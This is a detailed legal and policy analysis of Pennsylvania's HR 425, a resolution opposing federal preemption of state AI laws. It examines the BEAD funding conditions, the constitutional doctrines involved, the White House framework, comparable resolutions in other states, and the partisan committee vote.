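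The notice allows up to 97 days to settle which locations are eligible, 90 for bidding and 90 for NTIA's review. Together, these periods would run to June 2027 if counted from the date of the notice. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reported that six senators from both parties were still asking for the guidance on 30 September.

### How much money Pennsylvania could lose

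BEAD money goes mainly to building networks. The rest, called "non-deployment" money, is for other purposes, such as teaching digital skills or helping people afford devices. The order bars states with listed AI laws from receiving non-deployment money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". HR 425 also contains a demand about broadband money.

NTIA allocated Pennsylvania $1.16 billion in 2023. The state had to rewrite its plans after the Trump administration restructured the program in June 2025, as Technical.ly reported. The new rules dropped the preference for fiber-optic cable and favored the cheapest bids. In September 2025 the state calculated that it could serve every eligible location for $790,729,316 and save $350 million, according to the Pennsylvania Broadband Development Authority's *Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) Final Proposal* (2025). Those two figures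 total about $20 million less than the allocation, so the state did not count all the money left after construction as savings.

The construction figure later fell. On 29 April 2026, the day of the committee vote on HR 425, the Pennsylvania Broadband Development Authority (2026) announced an agreement with NTIA for $711,295,843 to connect 129,356 locations. It put the savings at "more than $400 million". At that point, the order's condition could have put at most about $449 million at risk, which is the full allocation minus the agreed amount. If the earlier $20 million gap still applied, the amount at risk would be nearer $430 million. Either way, more than a third of Pennsylvania's allocation was exposed, compared with about half nationally.

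In October the state made its first construction awards, totaling $448 million (Keith, 2026, *Pennsylvania Awards First $448 Million in BEAD Funding*). The total is similar to the leftover amount only by coincidence. These awards come out of the $711 million for building, and the order does not make a state ineligible for that money.

The amount at risk could still change. NTIA's new building round will draw on the same savings, so any new locations in Pennsylvania would leave less for other uses. Michael Santorelli of New York Law School estimated that the round would cost $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion nationally, or between about a quarter and almost half of what remains. The ban would probably not cover money that the state spends on more construction, because the order makes states ineligible only for "non-deployment funds".

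Declined grants could push the amount the other way. Charlotte Keith's *Why companies declined millions in PA rural broadband grants* (2026) reported in December that some companies had turned down awards, which could delay service in parts of Butler, Erie, McKean, Susquehanna and other counties. If the state cannot find replacements at the same price, construction costs will change again. An official in another state told Broadband Breakfast that the September notice did not seem to cover places where a winning bidder had refused to sign a contract, so Pennsylvania may have to rebid these areas separately.

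Besides the broadband funding, Section 5 requires every federal agency to review its discretionary grants, meaning those where officials have some choice over who receives them. Agencies must consider whether they can require states not to enact conflicting AI laws or, if a state already has one, to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasts. Section 5 requires only a review, which excludes formula programmes such as Medicaid. No one can calculate how much of this funding Pennsylvania could lose until agencies name the grants.

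Pennsylvania might also have trouble signing such an agreement. The state constitution allows only the legislature, or someone acting under its authority, to suspend a law. A governor who promised not to enforce an AI statute in return for a grant would risk a lawsuit in state court, and the closely divided legislature would have to agree on a bill to remove the legal doubt.

### Whether an order can displace state law

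Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, has argued since December 2025 that the administration lacks the power to preempt state AI laws. Four days after Trump signed the order, he wrote, "The president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws."

The case law mostly supports EPIC. The Supremacy Clause gives priority to the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, and does not mention presidential orders. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), President George W. Bush had directed state courts to follow a ruling by the International Court of Justice, and the Supreme Court held that this directive could not override Texas's rules of criminal procedure. An order can sometimes displace state law when it rests on power granted by Congress. In *Old Dominion Branch No. 496 v. Austin* (1974), the Court let an order on federal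 employees' labor relations displace state law. But Congress has given the President no comparable power over private AI companies.

EPIC's argument refutes the claim that the order itself voids state law. ZwillGen likewise advised companies that state AI laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress acts. But the administration can accept this and still use the order, because the task force would ask courts to apply the Constitution and existing federal law. The legal theories behind each lawsuit or grant condition therefore matter more than the order's legal status.

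### Interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts have long inferred that states may not interfere with that commerce too much even when Congress has passed no law, a rule known as the dormant Commerce Clause. The rule is strongest against protectionism, so courts would almost certainly strike down a Pennsylvania law that put safety duties only on AI companies from other states. But most state AI laws apply equally to local and outside companies, so the administration would need a different argument to challenge them.

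Its complaint about laws that reach beyond state borders became harder to win after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens. Nearly all the affected farms were in other states, and producers argued that California was in effect regulating farming across the country. The Supreme Court refused to treat such outside effects as nearly always unconstitutional. It reasoned that a company that sells in many states must normally comply with the laws of each.

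An AI developer could respond that a farm can separate its pigs by destination, while training a different model for each state is far more expensive. This difference would matter most for rules on how companies train models. It matters less for rules on the finished product, since a company can often add a label or switch off a feature for users in one state. A state law would also be vulnerable to legal challenge if it tried to regulate transactions entirely outside the state's borders, such as a California company's sale of a model to a customer in Texas.

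The administration could also rely on the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a neutral law fails if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Six justices in the pork case thought courts could still apply this test to laws that do not discriminate. But challengers seldom win under it, because judges are reluctant to weigh a company's costs against something like fraud prevention. The patchwork argument also fits the test badly, because a court would examine the burden of one state's law, while much of the cost of a patchwork comes from other states' laws.

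Even a successful lawsuit would remove only the law in question, or the unconstitutional part of it. The Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI law, but the state rewrote the law before any court ruled.

### Conflict with federal rules

The other ground that Section 3 suggests is preemption by existing federal regulations, but it is difficult to find one that conflicts with state law. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Supreme Court explained that preemption has to come from the Constitution or a valid federal statute, and that the enforcement priorities of federal officials are not enough. A general policy of light regulation would probably not be enough either. The task force would have a stronger case with a specific rule, such as a federal requirement for AI in medical devices that a manufacturer could not meet while also obeying state law.

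Federal agencies can preempt state laws by writing rules that conflict with them, but only within the powers Congress has given them. The Supreme Court applied that limit to the FCC in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986). A federal appeals court did so again in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), when it threw out the agency's attempt to bar all state net neutrality laws because the FCC had given up its own authority to impose such rules on internet providers. To preempt state disclosure rules for AI, the FCC would have to show that Congress gave it power over AI models. The FCC's main statute covers communication by wire and radio, which probably includes the networks that carry a chatbot's answers but not the model that produces them.

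The FTC has broader authority over business conduct, but the order calls for a policy statement, which does not bind companies or states as a regulation does. Courts also need not accept an agency's opinion that its statute preempts state law. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Food and Drug Administration had declared that its approval of drug labels preempted state injury claims, and the Supreme Court gave that view no weight. States have also enforced their own consumer-protection laws alongside the FTC for decades, which makes it hard to argue that Congress wanted the federal ban on deception to displace those laws.

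### Conditions on grants

The federal government has more freedom when it offers money, because a state can refuse. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. The Court also said that a condition must be clear, relate to the purpose of the programme and not require anything unconstitutional, and that the offer may not be so large that it amounts to compulsion.

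Pennsylvania would probably lose an argument that the threatened loss of funding amounts to compulsion. When the Supreme Court found compulsion in 2012, in the challenge to the Affordable Care Act's Medicaid expansion, states stood to lose funding worth more than 10 percent of their budgets. Pennsylvania's $449 million is a one-time sum, equal to less than 1 percent of the state's general budget of roughly $50 billion for a single year.

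Relatedness is a closer question. The order seems designed to address it, since it requires NTIA to explain how differing state AI laws threaten BEAD-funded networks and the growth of applications that use them. The claim about networks is hard to believe, because a law on AI hiring tools does not make it more expensive to lay cable in McKean County. The claim about applications is more plausible, because people have more reason to pay for fast internet if they can use more services on it, but by that reasoning NTIA could attach conditions about almost anything online.

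The most serious obstacle is that *Dole* concerned a condition written by Congress, whereas an agency needs authority from Congress to add its own. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, has enforced that requirement strictly. In *City of Philadelphia v. Attorney General* (2019), it held that the Justice Department could not require the city to help with immigration enforcement in return for police grants, because no statute allowed it to. The BEAD statute lists permitted uses for the money and lets NTIA approve others that further the programme's goals. It would be a stretch to read that power over spending as authority to decide which AI laws states may have.

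The Senate's 99–1 vote in 2025 to remove a BEAD condition on AI laws adds to the doubt. Judges are wary of drawing conclusions from bills that did not pass, but the proposal suggests that its supporters thought they needed new legislation.

The federal government also may not surprise states with new conditions after they have accepted a grant. Pennsylvania could argue that it joined BEAD and designed its programme years before the order. NTIA would answer that the April agreement covers only construction, and that it is free to set terms for money it has not yet released. That answer has some force, but NTIA would still lack statutory authority. The order's phrase "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law" would let NTIA impose a weak condition or none if its lawyers agreed that it lacked this authority.

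### The March 2026 framework

On 20 March 2026, the White House published the recommendation that Section 8 called for, titled the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It is four pages long, and Axios described it as more a list of priorities than a concrete plan. The framework has no legal force, but in it the White House asks Congress to preempt state AI laws, which avoids most of the problems above. A statute could expressly displace those laws without any need to prove a burden on commerce or stretch the FCC's powers.

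The framework asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", the phrase Just Security criticised for its uncertain meaning. It would bar states from regulating AI development at all, on the ground that development is inherently interstate and affects foreign policy and national security. States also could not penalise developers for a third party's unlawful use of their models. States could regulate people who use AI for something that would be legal without it, but could not "unduly burden" them. The "Made with AI" label would fall under this last rule, since advertising is legal without AI.

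Under the framework, states would keep their general laws against fraud and other harms to consumers and children, and could enforce them against AI companies. They would also keep zoning power over where companies build data centers, and control over their own governments' use of AI. These exemptions roughly match those in the order, except that the order protected "child safety protections" without qualification, while the framework protects generally applicable laws that keep children safe. A state could still apply its ban on child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images, but it might lose a law written specifically for chatbots that talk to children.

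In place of the state laws, the framework proposes some federal protections, including tools for parents and safeguards against unauthorised digital copies of a person's voice or likeness. It opposes a new federal agency to regulate AI and would rely on existing regulators and industry standards. Compared with the 2025 moratorium, it lets states regulate more in some areas and offers at least the outline of a national policy. But it has no ten-year limit, so a state that lost the power to regulate AI development would not get it back unless Congress changed the law.

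EPIC criticized the framework on policy grounds the day it appeared, calling it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems." EPIC's constitutional argument against the executive order does not apply to the framework, because Congress can preempt state law. Axios expected Republicans to struggle to fit everything the White House wanted into one bill that could also attract Democrats.

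## The resolution's text and its constitutional claims

Representative Haddock introduced HR 425 on 5 March 2026, fifteen days before the White House published its framework. The resolution therefore responds to the moratorium proposals of 2025 and the December executive order and does not mention the framework's plan for preemption without a time limit. Members could have updated the text before the April committee vote, but the committee appears to have reported it unchanged.

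### The recitals

As printed, HR 425 has twelve recitals, the "whereas" clauses in which sponsors give their reasons. The first three concern the promise of AI, including Pennsylvania's academic programmes and robotics research. The fourth lists dangers, among them discrimination, job losses, cybercrime, environmental harm and opaque decisions about hiring, housing and health care.

In the next three recitals, the sponsors argue that Pennsylvania has begun to deal with these harms and needs to be free to continue. The state laws they mention cover deepfakes, manipulated intimate images and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. These laws have little to do with how employers, landlords or hospitals use AI, so the sponsors' case depends partly on laws Pennsylvania might pass later.

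The eighth recital describes the 2025 budget and defence proposals as attempts to stop states and local governments from "enacting or enforcing" AI laws. However, the budget bill barred only enforcement, and the defence proposal had no public text to check the description against. The ninth recital summarises the executive order fairly, apart from a garbled name for the BEAD programme, but omits that the order threatens only non-deployment money, and only for states whose laws the Commerce Department lists as onerous.

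The last three recitals contain most of the argument. The resolution calls the federal preemption "unprecedented", warns that a "one-size-fits-all" national approach may not suit every state, and claims there is "bipartisan agreement" that states must keep their "sovereign right" to make AI laws. It also says the preemption violates "the principle of cooperative federalism".

The phrase "cooperative federalism" has less legal force than it may seem to have. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), Justice Samuel Alito applied it to a federal law on surface coal mining that let each state run the federal programme itself or leave the job to Washington. Cooperative federalism in this sense is a method Congress may choose when it writes a statute. The sponsors could fairly say that a moratorium abandons the method, but that would not violate any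 constitutional rule.

### Who would receive which request

Two "resolved" clauses follow the recitals. In the first, the House would urge Congress to stop all work on legislation imposing a moratorium. It would also recognize AI's benefits and risks, acknowledge the importance of state regulation and reaffirm the General Assembly's "sovereign authority" to protect Pennsylvanians. The second clause contains five numbered actions.

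Action 1 affirms the General Assembly's right to legislate on AI. In action 2, the House would urge Congress to "withdraw, amend or oppose" any bill that imposes a blanket moratorium. In action 3, it would urge President Trump and the Justice Department to stop threatening to sue over state AI laws or to withhold broadband money from states that pass them. In action 4, it would ask Pennsylvania's members of Congress to work for "a regulatory framework that respects state authority". Under action 5, the chief clerk would send out copies of the resolution.

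Action 3 covers only part of the executive order. NTIA, part of the Commerce Department, controls the broadband grants, so Pennsylvania could lose the money even if the Justice Department did everything the House asked. Trump could order both departments to stop. But the sponsors make no request about the order's other methods, such as its review of discretionary grants or the work it assigns to the FCC and FTC. The Justice Department might not receive the request, because the clerk's list of recipients includes the White House but not the department.

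### Which federal laws HR 425 would accept

The resolution's requests to Congress and to the Pennsylvania delegation are not entirely consistent. The first resolved clause opposes any moratorium on state AI regulation, however short or narrow. That wording covers the ten-year ban of May 2025, the shorter and narrower Blackburn–Cruz compromise, and the three-year ban in a June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act, a federal bill. *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026), from Senator Michael Moore's office, describes the three-year ban as applying to state laws on developing AI models.

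A moratorium is normally temporary, and none of the resolution's requests to Congress mentions permanent preemption. A member of Congress could therefore vote for the White House framework, which would preempt state laws with no end date, and claim to have done what the first clause asks. The sponsors surely did not intend this, since the recitals object to federal preemption in general and a permanent ban takes more from the states than a temporary one.

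Action 2 appears narrower because of the word "blanket". The U.S. House's 2025 ban would count as blanket because it covered almost every use of AI, but a two-year pause on state rules for training the largest models probably would not. The word "amend" also suggests that the Pennsylvania House might accept a limited moratorium, because the simplest way to amend a blanket one is to add exceptions. Action 2 is broader than the first clause in one respect, because it also protects local rules, such as a Philadelphia ordinance on AI, while the first clause mentions only state-level regulation.

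Action 4 invites Congress to legislate. Floor preemption would fit it best, since Pennsylvania could keep its stricter rules. The House might also accept an arrangement like the coal-mining programme, in which Pennsylvania would choose whether to run federal AI rules itself. It is less clear whether ceiling preemption would fit, because "respects state authority" is not a legal term. A supporter of a ceiling could argue that a generous savings clause would meet that standard if it preserved states' fraud laws and their power over schools and police.

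The wording makes most sense if "blanket" adds emphasis and does not limit the request. On that reading, the House opposes every moratorium but remains open to a federal law that leaves states room to act. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, 36 attorneys general made a similar request in their November 2025 letter. They asked Congress not to impose a "blanket moratorium" and wanted federal and state governments to develop rules together instead.

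In *Oppose H.R 425*, a memo to the committee on the day of its vote, the Pennsylvania Chamber of Business and Industry objected that the resolution "endorses a state-by-state approach" when it should support "clear national standards" (Riggleman, 2026). The recital against one-size-fits-all rules gives this reading some support, but action 4 counts against it. The sponsors could have prevented the misunderstanding by adding a sentence in support of federal minimum standards.

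The resolution would bind no one, so no court will have to decide between these readings. A member of Congress who favored a limited moratorium could cite action 2, and one who favored a national ceiling could cite action 4.

### "Sovereign" authority and the Tenth Amendment

In action 1, the House would affirm the General Assembly's "sovereign right and constitutional responsibility" to legislate for Pennsylvanians, including on AI. Ciresi used similar language after the committee vote, when he accused the federal government of "overriding states' sovereign right" to pass AI measures, according to the Pennsylvania House Democrats.

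States are sovereign in the sense that they have a general power to make laws. Pennsylvania can require a "Made with AI" label without federal permission, whereas Congress can pass a similar law only under a power the Constitution gives it. But if "sovereign" means that Congress cannot override a state's law, the claim that states are sovereign is mostly wrong.

HR 425 does not cite the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states, or to the people, "powers not delegated to the United States by the Constitution". Ohio's two resolutions do cite it, but they add the word "explicitly". According to their recitals, powers not explicitly delegated remain with the states, and the power to regulate AI is not explicitly delegated.

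Congress considered almost exactly that idea in 1789 and rejected it. The Constitution Annotated's *Tenth Amendment* (2022) recounts that both chambers refused to insert "expressly" before "delegated", although the Articles of Confederation had included the word. James Madison told the House that if Congress had a power, it could use it even if doing so interfered with state laws, "or even the Constitutions of the States". The Supreme Court relied on the word's absence in *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), when it held that Congress also has implied powers.

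The Constitution does not mention railroads or aircraft either, but Congress regulates both through its power over interstate commerce and could regulate most commercial AI the same way.

The sponsors' claim would have been stronger a century ago. In 1918 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on shipping goods made with child labor, partly because it thought Congress had invaded powers reserved to the states. The Court overruled that decision in *United States v. Darby* (1941) and described the Tenth Amendment as only "a truism". In 1985 it went further and held that states must rely mainly on politics to protect themselves from the commerce power. The Court has since retreated from that position, but a state that objects to a valid use of federal power still has few remedies in court. It can still lobby Congress, and HR 425 is a small part of that lobbying.

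### What *Murphy* forbids

Since 1992 the Supreme Court has enforced one firm limit on Congress, the anti-commandeering rule. Congress may regulate people and companies, but it may not order state governments to regulate them on its behalf. That year the Court struck down a requirement that states either regulate radioactive waste as Congress instructed or take ownership of it. In 1997 it applied the rule to a law that made local police run background checks on gun buyers.

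*Murphy* extended the rule to cover federal orders that forbid states to act, as well as those that require them to act. A 1992 federal law made it unlawful for most states to "authorize" sports gambling but did not make such gambling a federal crime. New Jersey legalised sports betting in 2012 to help Atlantic City's struggling casinos, and after losing in court it tried again in 2014 by repealing parts of its old ban. The major sports leagues sued both times. They argued that the earlier cases did not apply because Congress had only forbidden New Jersey to do something, not required it to do anything.

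The U.S. Supreme Court called this distinction "empty". Alito compared the law to federal officers sitting in a state legislature with the power to stop members from voting. He gave three reasons for the rule: it protects individual liberty by dividing power, lets voters see which government to blame for a law, and stops Congress from passing the costs of its policies to the states.

This means Congress could not order the General Assembly to pass an AI labelling law or forbid it from repealing one. Congress also could not make Pennsylvania's attorney general enforce a federal labelling rule.

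### Why Congress may still preempt

An AI moratorium and the sports-betting law in *Murphy* are both prohibitions addressed to states. The National Law Review quoted the 2025 House text as providing that "no State or political subdivision thereof may enforce" a law regulating AI. On a quick reading, this similarity might suggest that *Murphy* rules out a moratorium too.

The Court avoided that result by setting two conditions for valid preemption. First, Congress must be using a power the Constitution gives it. Second, the provision must be best read as regulating private actors, not the states themselves. Congress can meet the second condition by placing duties on companies or, according to the Constitution Annotated, by giving them a federal right to be free from state regulation.

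Alito's example was the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, under which no state may "enact or enforce" a law relating to an airline's rates, routes or services. Alito read this as giving airlines a federal right to set their own fares and routes, subject only to federal limits, even though the wording appears to command legislatures. The sports-betting law, by contrast, gave no one a right to take bets. Anyone who opened a betting business without state authorization would neither have violated the provision nor been protected by it.

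An AI moratorium is more like the airline law. If Congress barred Pennsylvania from enforcing the "Made with AI" law, advertisers would gain a right to leave out the label, which they could rely on in court if the state tried to fine them. The commerce power would probably cover most of the ban because AI products are sold across state lines. Using the word "enact" in a ban would make little difference, since the airline law uses it too.

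Opponents could still argue that Congress had regulated airlines for decades before 1978 and kept some federal controls afterwards, whereas a bare moratorium would impose no new federal duty on AI companies. A court might therefore see the moratorium as only an order to the states. This argument would probably fail, because a right to be free from state regulation seems to be enough under *Murphy*. Congress could strengthen its position by writing the ban as a right of companies to develop and sell AI, or by adding some federal rules for those companies.

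A moratorium would be most vulnerable to constitutional challenge where it reached a state's control over its own agencies. If Pennsylvania had forbidden its state police to use facial recognition without a warrant, the 2025 House ban might have stopped it from enforcing that rule, because the ban's exceptions did not specifically cover a state's own use of AI. A software company could claim a right to offer its product to the police, but hardly a right to have them use it. A court could therefore easily conclude that Congress was controlling a state government rather than regulating private conduct.

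The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering* summarises the general rule that Congress can preempt state law only by directly regulating private actors. The General Assembly may therefore be "sovereign" over whether it votes for an AI law, even if Congress preempts that law so that no one has to obey it.

### Earlier federal bans

The sponsors presumably used "unprecedented Federal preemption" to describe attempts at preemption. When Haddock introduced HR 425, both bills had failed to block state AI laws, and the executive order could not displace any by itself. In a November 2025 letter released by Representative Matsui's office (2025), members of Congress who opposed the planned order had already called it an "unprecedented, sweeping effort" to strip states of their power to regulate AI.

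The closest precedent is the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998. For three years, it barred states and local governments from introducing taxes on internet access and from imposing "multiple or discriminatory" taxes on electronic commerce. For example, two states could not both tax the same online sale without giving credit for the other's tax, and a state could not tax an online purchase while exempting the same purchase in a shop. Supporters worried that thousands of state and local tax authorities would hold back a young industry.

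The 1998 federal law temporarily banned one kind of state law about a new technology. Congress did not replace the blocked state taxes with a federal one. An AI moratorium without federal replacement rules would follow the same model, so the sponsors of HR 425 could not accurately call a moratorium a new idea.

But the 1998 ban was far narrower. It applied only to taxes, and states could keep the internet access taxes they were collecting before October 1998. They could still charge ordinary sales tax on goods bought online, within the usual limits on taxing distant sellers. The 2025 House ban would have covered most kinds of AI law, including those already enacted.

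The sponsors could have cited the later history of the tax ban. Congress extended it several times and made it permanent in 2016, and states that had kept their older access taxes had to end them by mid-2020. A later Congress could likewise keep renewing an AI moratorium, so a promise that it would end after three, five or ten years would offer little assurance.

Other federal laws have restricted states without a time limit. The airline law is one, and a similar 1994 law banned most state regulation of trucking prices and routes. The sports-betting law also had no end date, although it exempted states that already allowed some betting. Each of these laws dealt with a single industry or activity, but a general ban on state AI laws would affect many fields where companies use AI, including hiring, medicine, advertising, banking and policing.

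The executive order also had a recent precedent. In April 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14260, *Protecting American Energy From State Overreach*, which told the Attorney General to identify state laws that burden energy production and act to stop their enforcement. The AI order added the threat to broadband money. The National Law Review more modestly called the 2025 House ban the "most aggressive federal attempt yet to preempt state-level AI regulation", a description that is easier to defend than HR 425's "unprecedented".

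### "Bipartisan agreement"

HR 425 has no Republican sponsor, and the Altoona Mirror reported that no Republican voted for it in committee. But the twelfth recital is about agreement "among several states, including Pennsylvania", so the sponsors could still be right about wider opinion.

The evidence from 2025 partly supports them. Republicans, including some from Pennsylvania, signed the letters from state legislators and attorneys general. The National Conference of State Legislatures, a bipartisan organisation that represents the legislatures themselves, also opposed the ban. Tabin (2025), in *Written Testimony on behalf of the National Conference of State Legislatures*, told a Vermont committee that this position came from a resolution the Conference had approved unanimously. The vote took place in August 2024, nine months before House Republicans proposed the moratorium. It is good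 evidence that members shared a general principle, but they had not seen the ban that the Conference later used the resolution to oppose.

Most of this agreement was opposition to a particular federal ban. The recital claims broader agreement that states "must maintain" their right to make AI laws, but signing the letters did not commit anyone to that position.

### Similar resolutions in Ohio and North Carolina

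Ohio provides better evidence that the objection is bipartisan. In December 2025, days after Trump signed the order, Representative Christine Cockley, a Democrat, and Senator Louis Blessing III, a Republican, submitted companion resolutions in the Ohio General Assembly. *H. C. R. No. 31* and *S. C. R. No. 14* are almost identical.

The Ohio resolutions are worded more harshly than Pennsylvania's. Their sponsors condemn a moratorium "in all of its iterations", which would include even a narrow or short one. They accuse large AI companies of lobbying for the ban and argue that it puts profits ahead of Americans' health and safety. They also call executive orders that try to legislate AI policy "blatantly unconstitutional". They do not request a federal framework, so the Pennsylvania Chamber's complaint about HR 425 would fit the Ohio resolutions better.

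The Ohio resolution also wrongly states that Congress "rejected" a moratorium in the defence bill, when negotiators had left it out before any recorded vote. It also urges members of Congress to keep such language out of executive orders, which Congress does not write. HR 425 sensibly addresses that complaint to the President.

Blessing's reasons had little to do with party. "Very simply, it doesn't matter who is in the White House," he said in WDTN's *Ohio lawmakers push back on White House AI resolution* (2025). He also objected to giving up state authority while waiting for Congress to act. But a spokesman for the Senate's Republican majority said the resolution represented Blessing's "own personal opinion". In June 2026, Blessing and a Massachusetts Democrat, Senator Michael Moore, led a letter from 203 legislators in 42 states against the three-year ban in the draft Great American AI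 Act.

The North Carolina General Assembly's *House Resolution 1177* (2026) is milder and concentrates on consumer protection. Its title opposes federal moratoria that would stop states from "enforcing existing laws". The resolution urges Congress to keep allowing states to regulate harmful uses of AI, investigate them and pass laws against the harm they do to consumers. It also calls for the state to be able to pursue dishonest businesses whether or not they use AI. The tracker PolicyRisk lists three Democrats and one Republican as sponsors.

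This request would be easier for Congress to satisfy. Both the 2025 House ban and the White House framework would have left general consumer-protection laws in place, meeting much of what the North Carolina sponsors wanted. The sponsors would still have had reason to object if Congress blocked new laws aimed specifically at AI scams. Unlike the other three resolutions, HR 1177 contains no instruction to send a copy to Congress.

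| Resolution | What its sponsors oppose | Sponsors | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania HR 425 | Any moratorium in one clause, a "blanket" one in another | Seven Democrats | Left committee, April 2026 |
| Ohio HCR 31 | A moratorium "in all of its iterations" | One Democrat | Still in House committee, August 2026 |
| Ohio SCR 14 | A moratorium "in all of its iterations" | One Republican | Still in Senate committee, August 2026 |
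| North Carolina HR 1177 | Federal limits on state consumer protection | Three Democrats, one Republican | Still in House committee, June 2026 |

The Ohio Senate's committee on financial institutions, insurance and technology held one hearing on Blessing's resolution, on 12 May 2026. The Ohio House of Representatives' *Senate Concurrent Resolution 14* lists only Blessing as a witness. The Ohio Senate's *Senate Concurrent Resolution 14* showed no committee report by August, and the Ohio House of Representatives showed none for Cockley's version. In North Carolina, the House sent HR 1177 to its Rules Committee on 4 May, and the North Carolina General Assembly (2026) had recorded no further action by June.

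HR 425 moved furthest of these four resolutions, though it had no Republican sponsor. Party control probably explains this better than the wording does. Democrats hold the majority in the Pennsylvania House and could report the resolution without Republican votes, while Republicans control both chambers in Ohio and the House in North Carolina. Blessing's resolution needed support from his own party, and the caucus spokesman had already distanced the caucus from it.

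## The committee vote, the arguments and the resolution's later course

Only Democrats voted to send HR 425 out of committee on 29 April 2026, and the full House approved it on 30 September. Most of the reported arguments about the resolution come from the April meeting and from a memo that a business group sent the committee that day.

### The April meeting

Haddock told the Communications and Technology Committee that states must be free to set standards for responsible AI use, the Altoona Mirror reported. His reasons were that Congress had not taken up AI legislation and that the executive order would penalise states that passed AI laws. The first claim was too broad. Congress had spent months on attempts to block state laws, and in May 2025 it had enacted the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made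 with AI. But it had passed no general AI law, which is presumably what Haddock meant. His description of the order was more accurate, though in April the Commerce Department had not yet published the list of state laws on which the broadband penalty depends.

Ciresi, the committee's chair, presented the resolution as preparation for more state laws. In the Pennsylvania House Democrats' announcement, he credited AI with "significant economic growth" in Pennsylvania but wanted "strong guardrails" against misinformation and manipulation. He also said the federal government had "abandoned efforts to regulate the technology". That was exaggerated, since the White House framework had proposed some federal protections five weeks earlier, but the claim had some basis, since the framework proposed no new regulator.

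Representative Gary Day, a Lehigh County Republican, is the only opponent on the committee whose reasons the Mirror reported. He argued that AI is changing quickly and that the federal government should have the chance to lead.

This would be compatible with HR 425 if taking the lead meant setting federal minimum standards, but not if it meant making states wait while Congress decided what to do, which would be a moratorium. The speed of change alone does not favor either level of government. A federal law can go out of date as fast as a Pennsylvania one, and Congress would usually need 60 votes in the Senate to fix it.

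The Pennsylvania Chamber of Business and Industry opposed the resolution on behalf of nearly 12,000 member companies. Riggleman, its director of government affairs, warned the committee that "50 different regulatory frameworks" would burden employers, make it harder for them to adopt useful AI tools and discourage investment. After the vote, PA Chamber's *Last Week in the Legislature* described HR 425 as resisting "federal efforts to set nationwide rules for artificial intelligence". That description partly fits the White House framework but not the 2025 moratorium, which contained no nationwide rules.

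The 14–12 result matched the parties' seats on the committee. Such splits are common in the Pennsylvania House. The Chamber's summary of the same week lists another 14–12 committee vote, on reporting hazardous spills, but a different committee voted 26–0 to ban certain long-lasting chemicals from consumer products.

### Republican support in 2025

The committee's Republicans had supported AI measures before. In April 2025, at its first voting meeting, the committee unanimously approved HR 81, which would ask Congress to make clear that nobody can copyright works generated by a machine, according to the Pennsylvania House Democratic Caucus' *PA House Communications & Technology Committee unanimously approves measure calling on Congress*. On the day it split over HR 425, the committee also unanimously approved House Bill 2314, a public education campaign on AI that Ciresi sponsored with Jason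 Ortitay, the senior Republican. (Accounts differ on House Bill 95, the advertising disclosure bill. The Mirror reported that the committee delayed its vote, while the House Democrats listed the bill among the measures reported out.)

Given these votes, the Republican opposition to HR 425 probably did not come from opposition to state AI laws in general or to resolutions addressed to Congress.

The contrast with the letters of 2025 is sharper. Topper, the House Republican leader, had signed the legislators' letter against the ten-year ban, and the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General noted in November 2025 that Attorney General Sunday had objected to federal preemption twice. Some of the contrast comes from comparing different people, since Sunday is not a legislator and Pennycuick, another Republican signatory, is a state senator, so neither could vote on HR 425.

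Signers of the legislators' letter could also still support other kinds of preemption. HR 425 criticises a Republican president's executive order as well as the moratorium, and members voted on it after the White House had published a plan for national legislation. It is unknown whether any of these differences decided a vote. Day's reported explanation was that Washington should lead, and he did not mention the letters.

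### The case for one national rule

The Chamber's memo contains an argument that supporters of federal preemption have used since 2025. Set out in full, it runs as follows:

1. AI operates across state borders.
2. Differing state rules raise employers' costs and create legal uncertainty.
3. Small and mid-sized businesses suffer most.
4. A uniform federal framework would remove these costs and still protect consumers.

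Few people dispute that AI crosses state borders, but this supports the Chamber's argument less than the Chamber suggests. Cars, food and insurance policies also cross state borders, and states regulate all of them. A national market gives Congress the power to replace state rules, as it did for airlines, but does not show that Congress should use that power.

The interstate argument is strongest for rules on training AI models, as it is in a dormant Commerce Clause case, because those rules affect customers everywhere. But a hospital in Altoona that uses AI to read scans treats patients in one state, under a state licence, and Pennsylvania can regulate what the hospital does without changing the product for anyone else. The argument therefore supports national rules for building AI models better than national rules for every use of them.

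### What a patchwork costs

Many states have no broad AI law, so the fifty frameworks are a prediction. Counts of state activity can make the patchwork look larger than it is. The National Conference of State Legislatures reported that 38 states adopted or enacted about 100 AI measures in 2025. Its examples included a North Dakota law against using robots to stalk people, a New York law about state agencies' own automated tools, and a New Jersey resolution that only asked AI companies for voluntary commitments. None of these would require an ordinary employer to do anything. A better measure of the burden would be how many duties apply to the same company for the same product, and how much those duties differ.

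Even then, different rules do not always conflict. Suppose Pennsylvania required the words "Made with AI" throughout an advertisement and Ohio required them for three seconds. An advertiser could satisfy both states by showing the label throughout. If the two states defined "made with AI" differently, compliance would be harder, because the advertiser's lawyers would need to check each advertisement against both definitions, even if neither turned out to apply. Much of the cost of a patchwork of state laws probably comes from this kind of checking, which companies pay for even when no two laws contradict each other.

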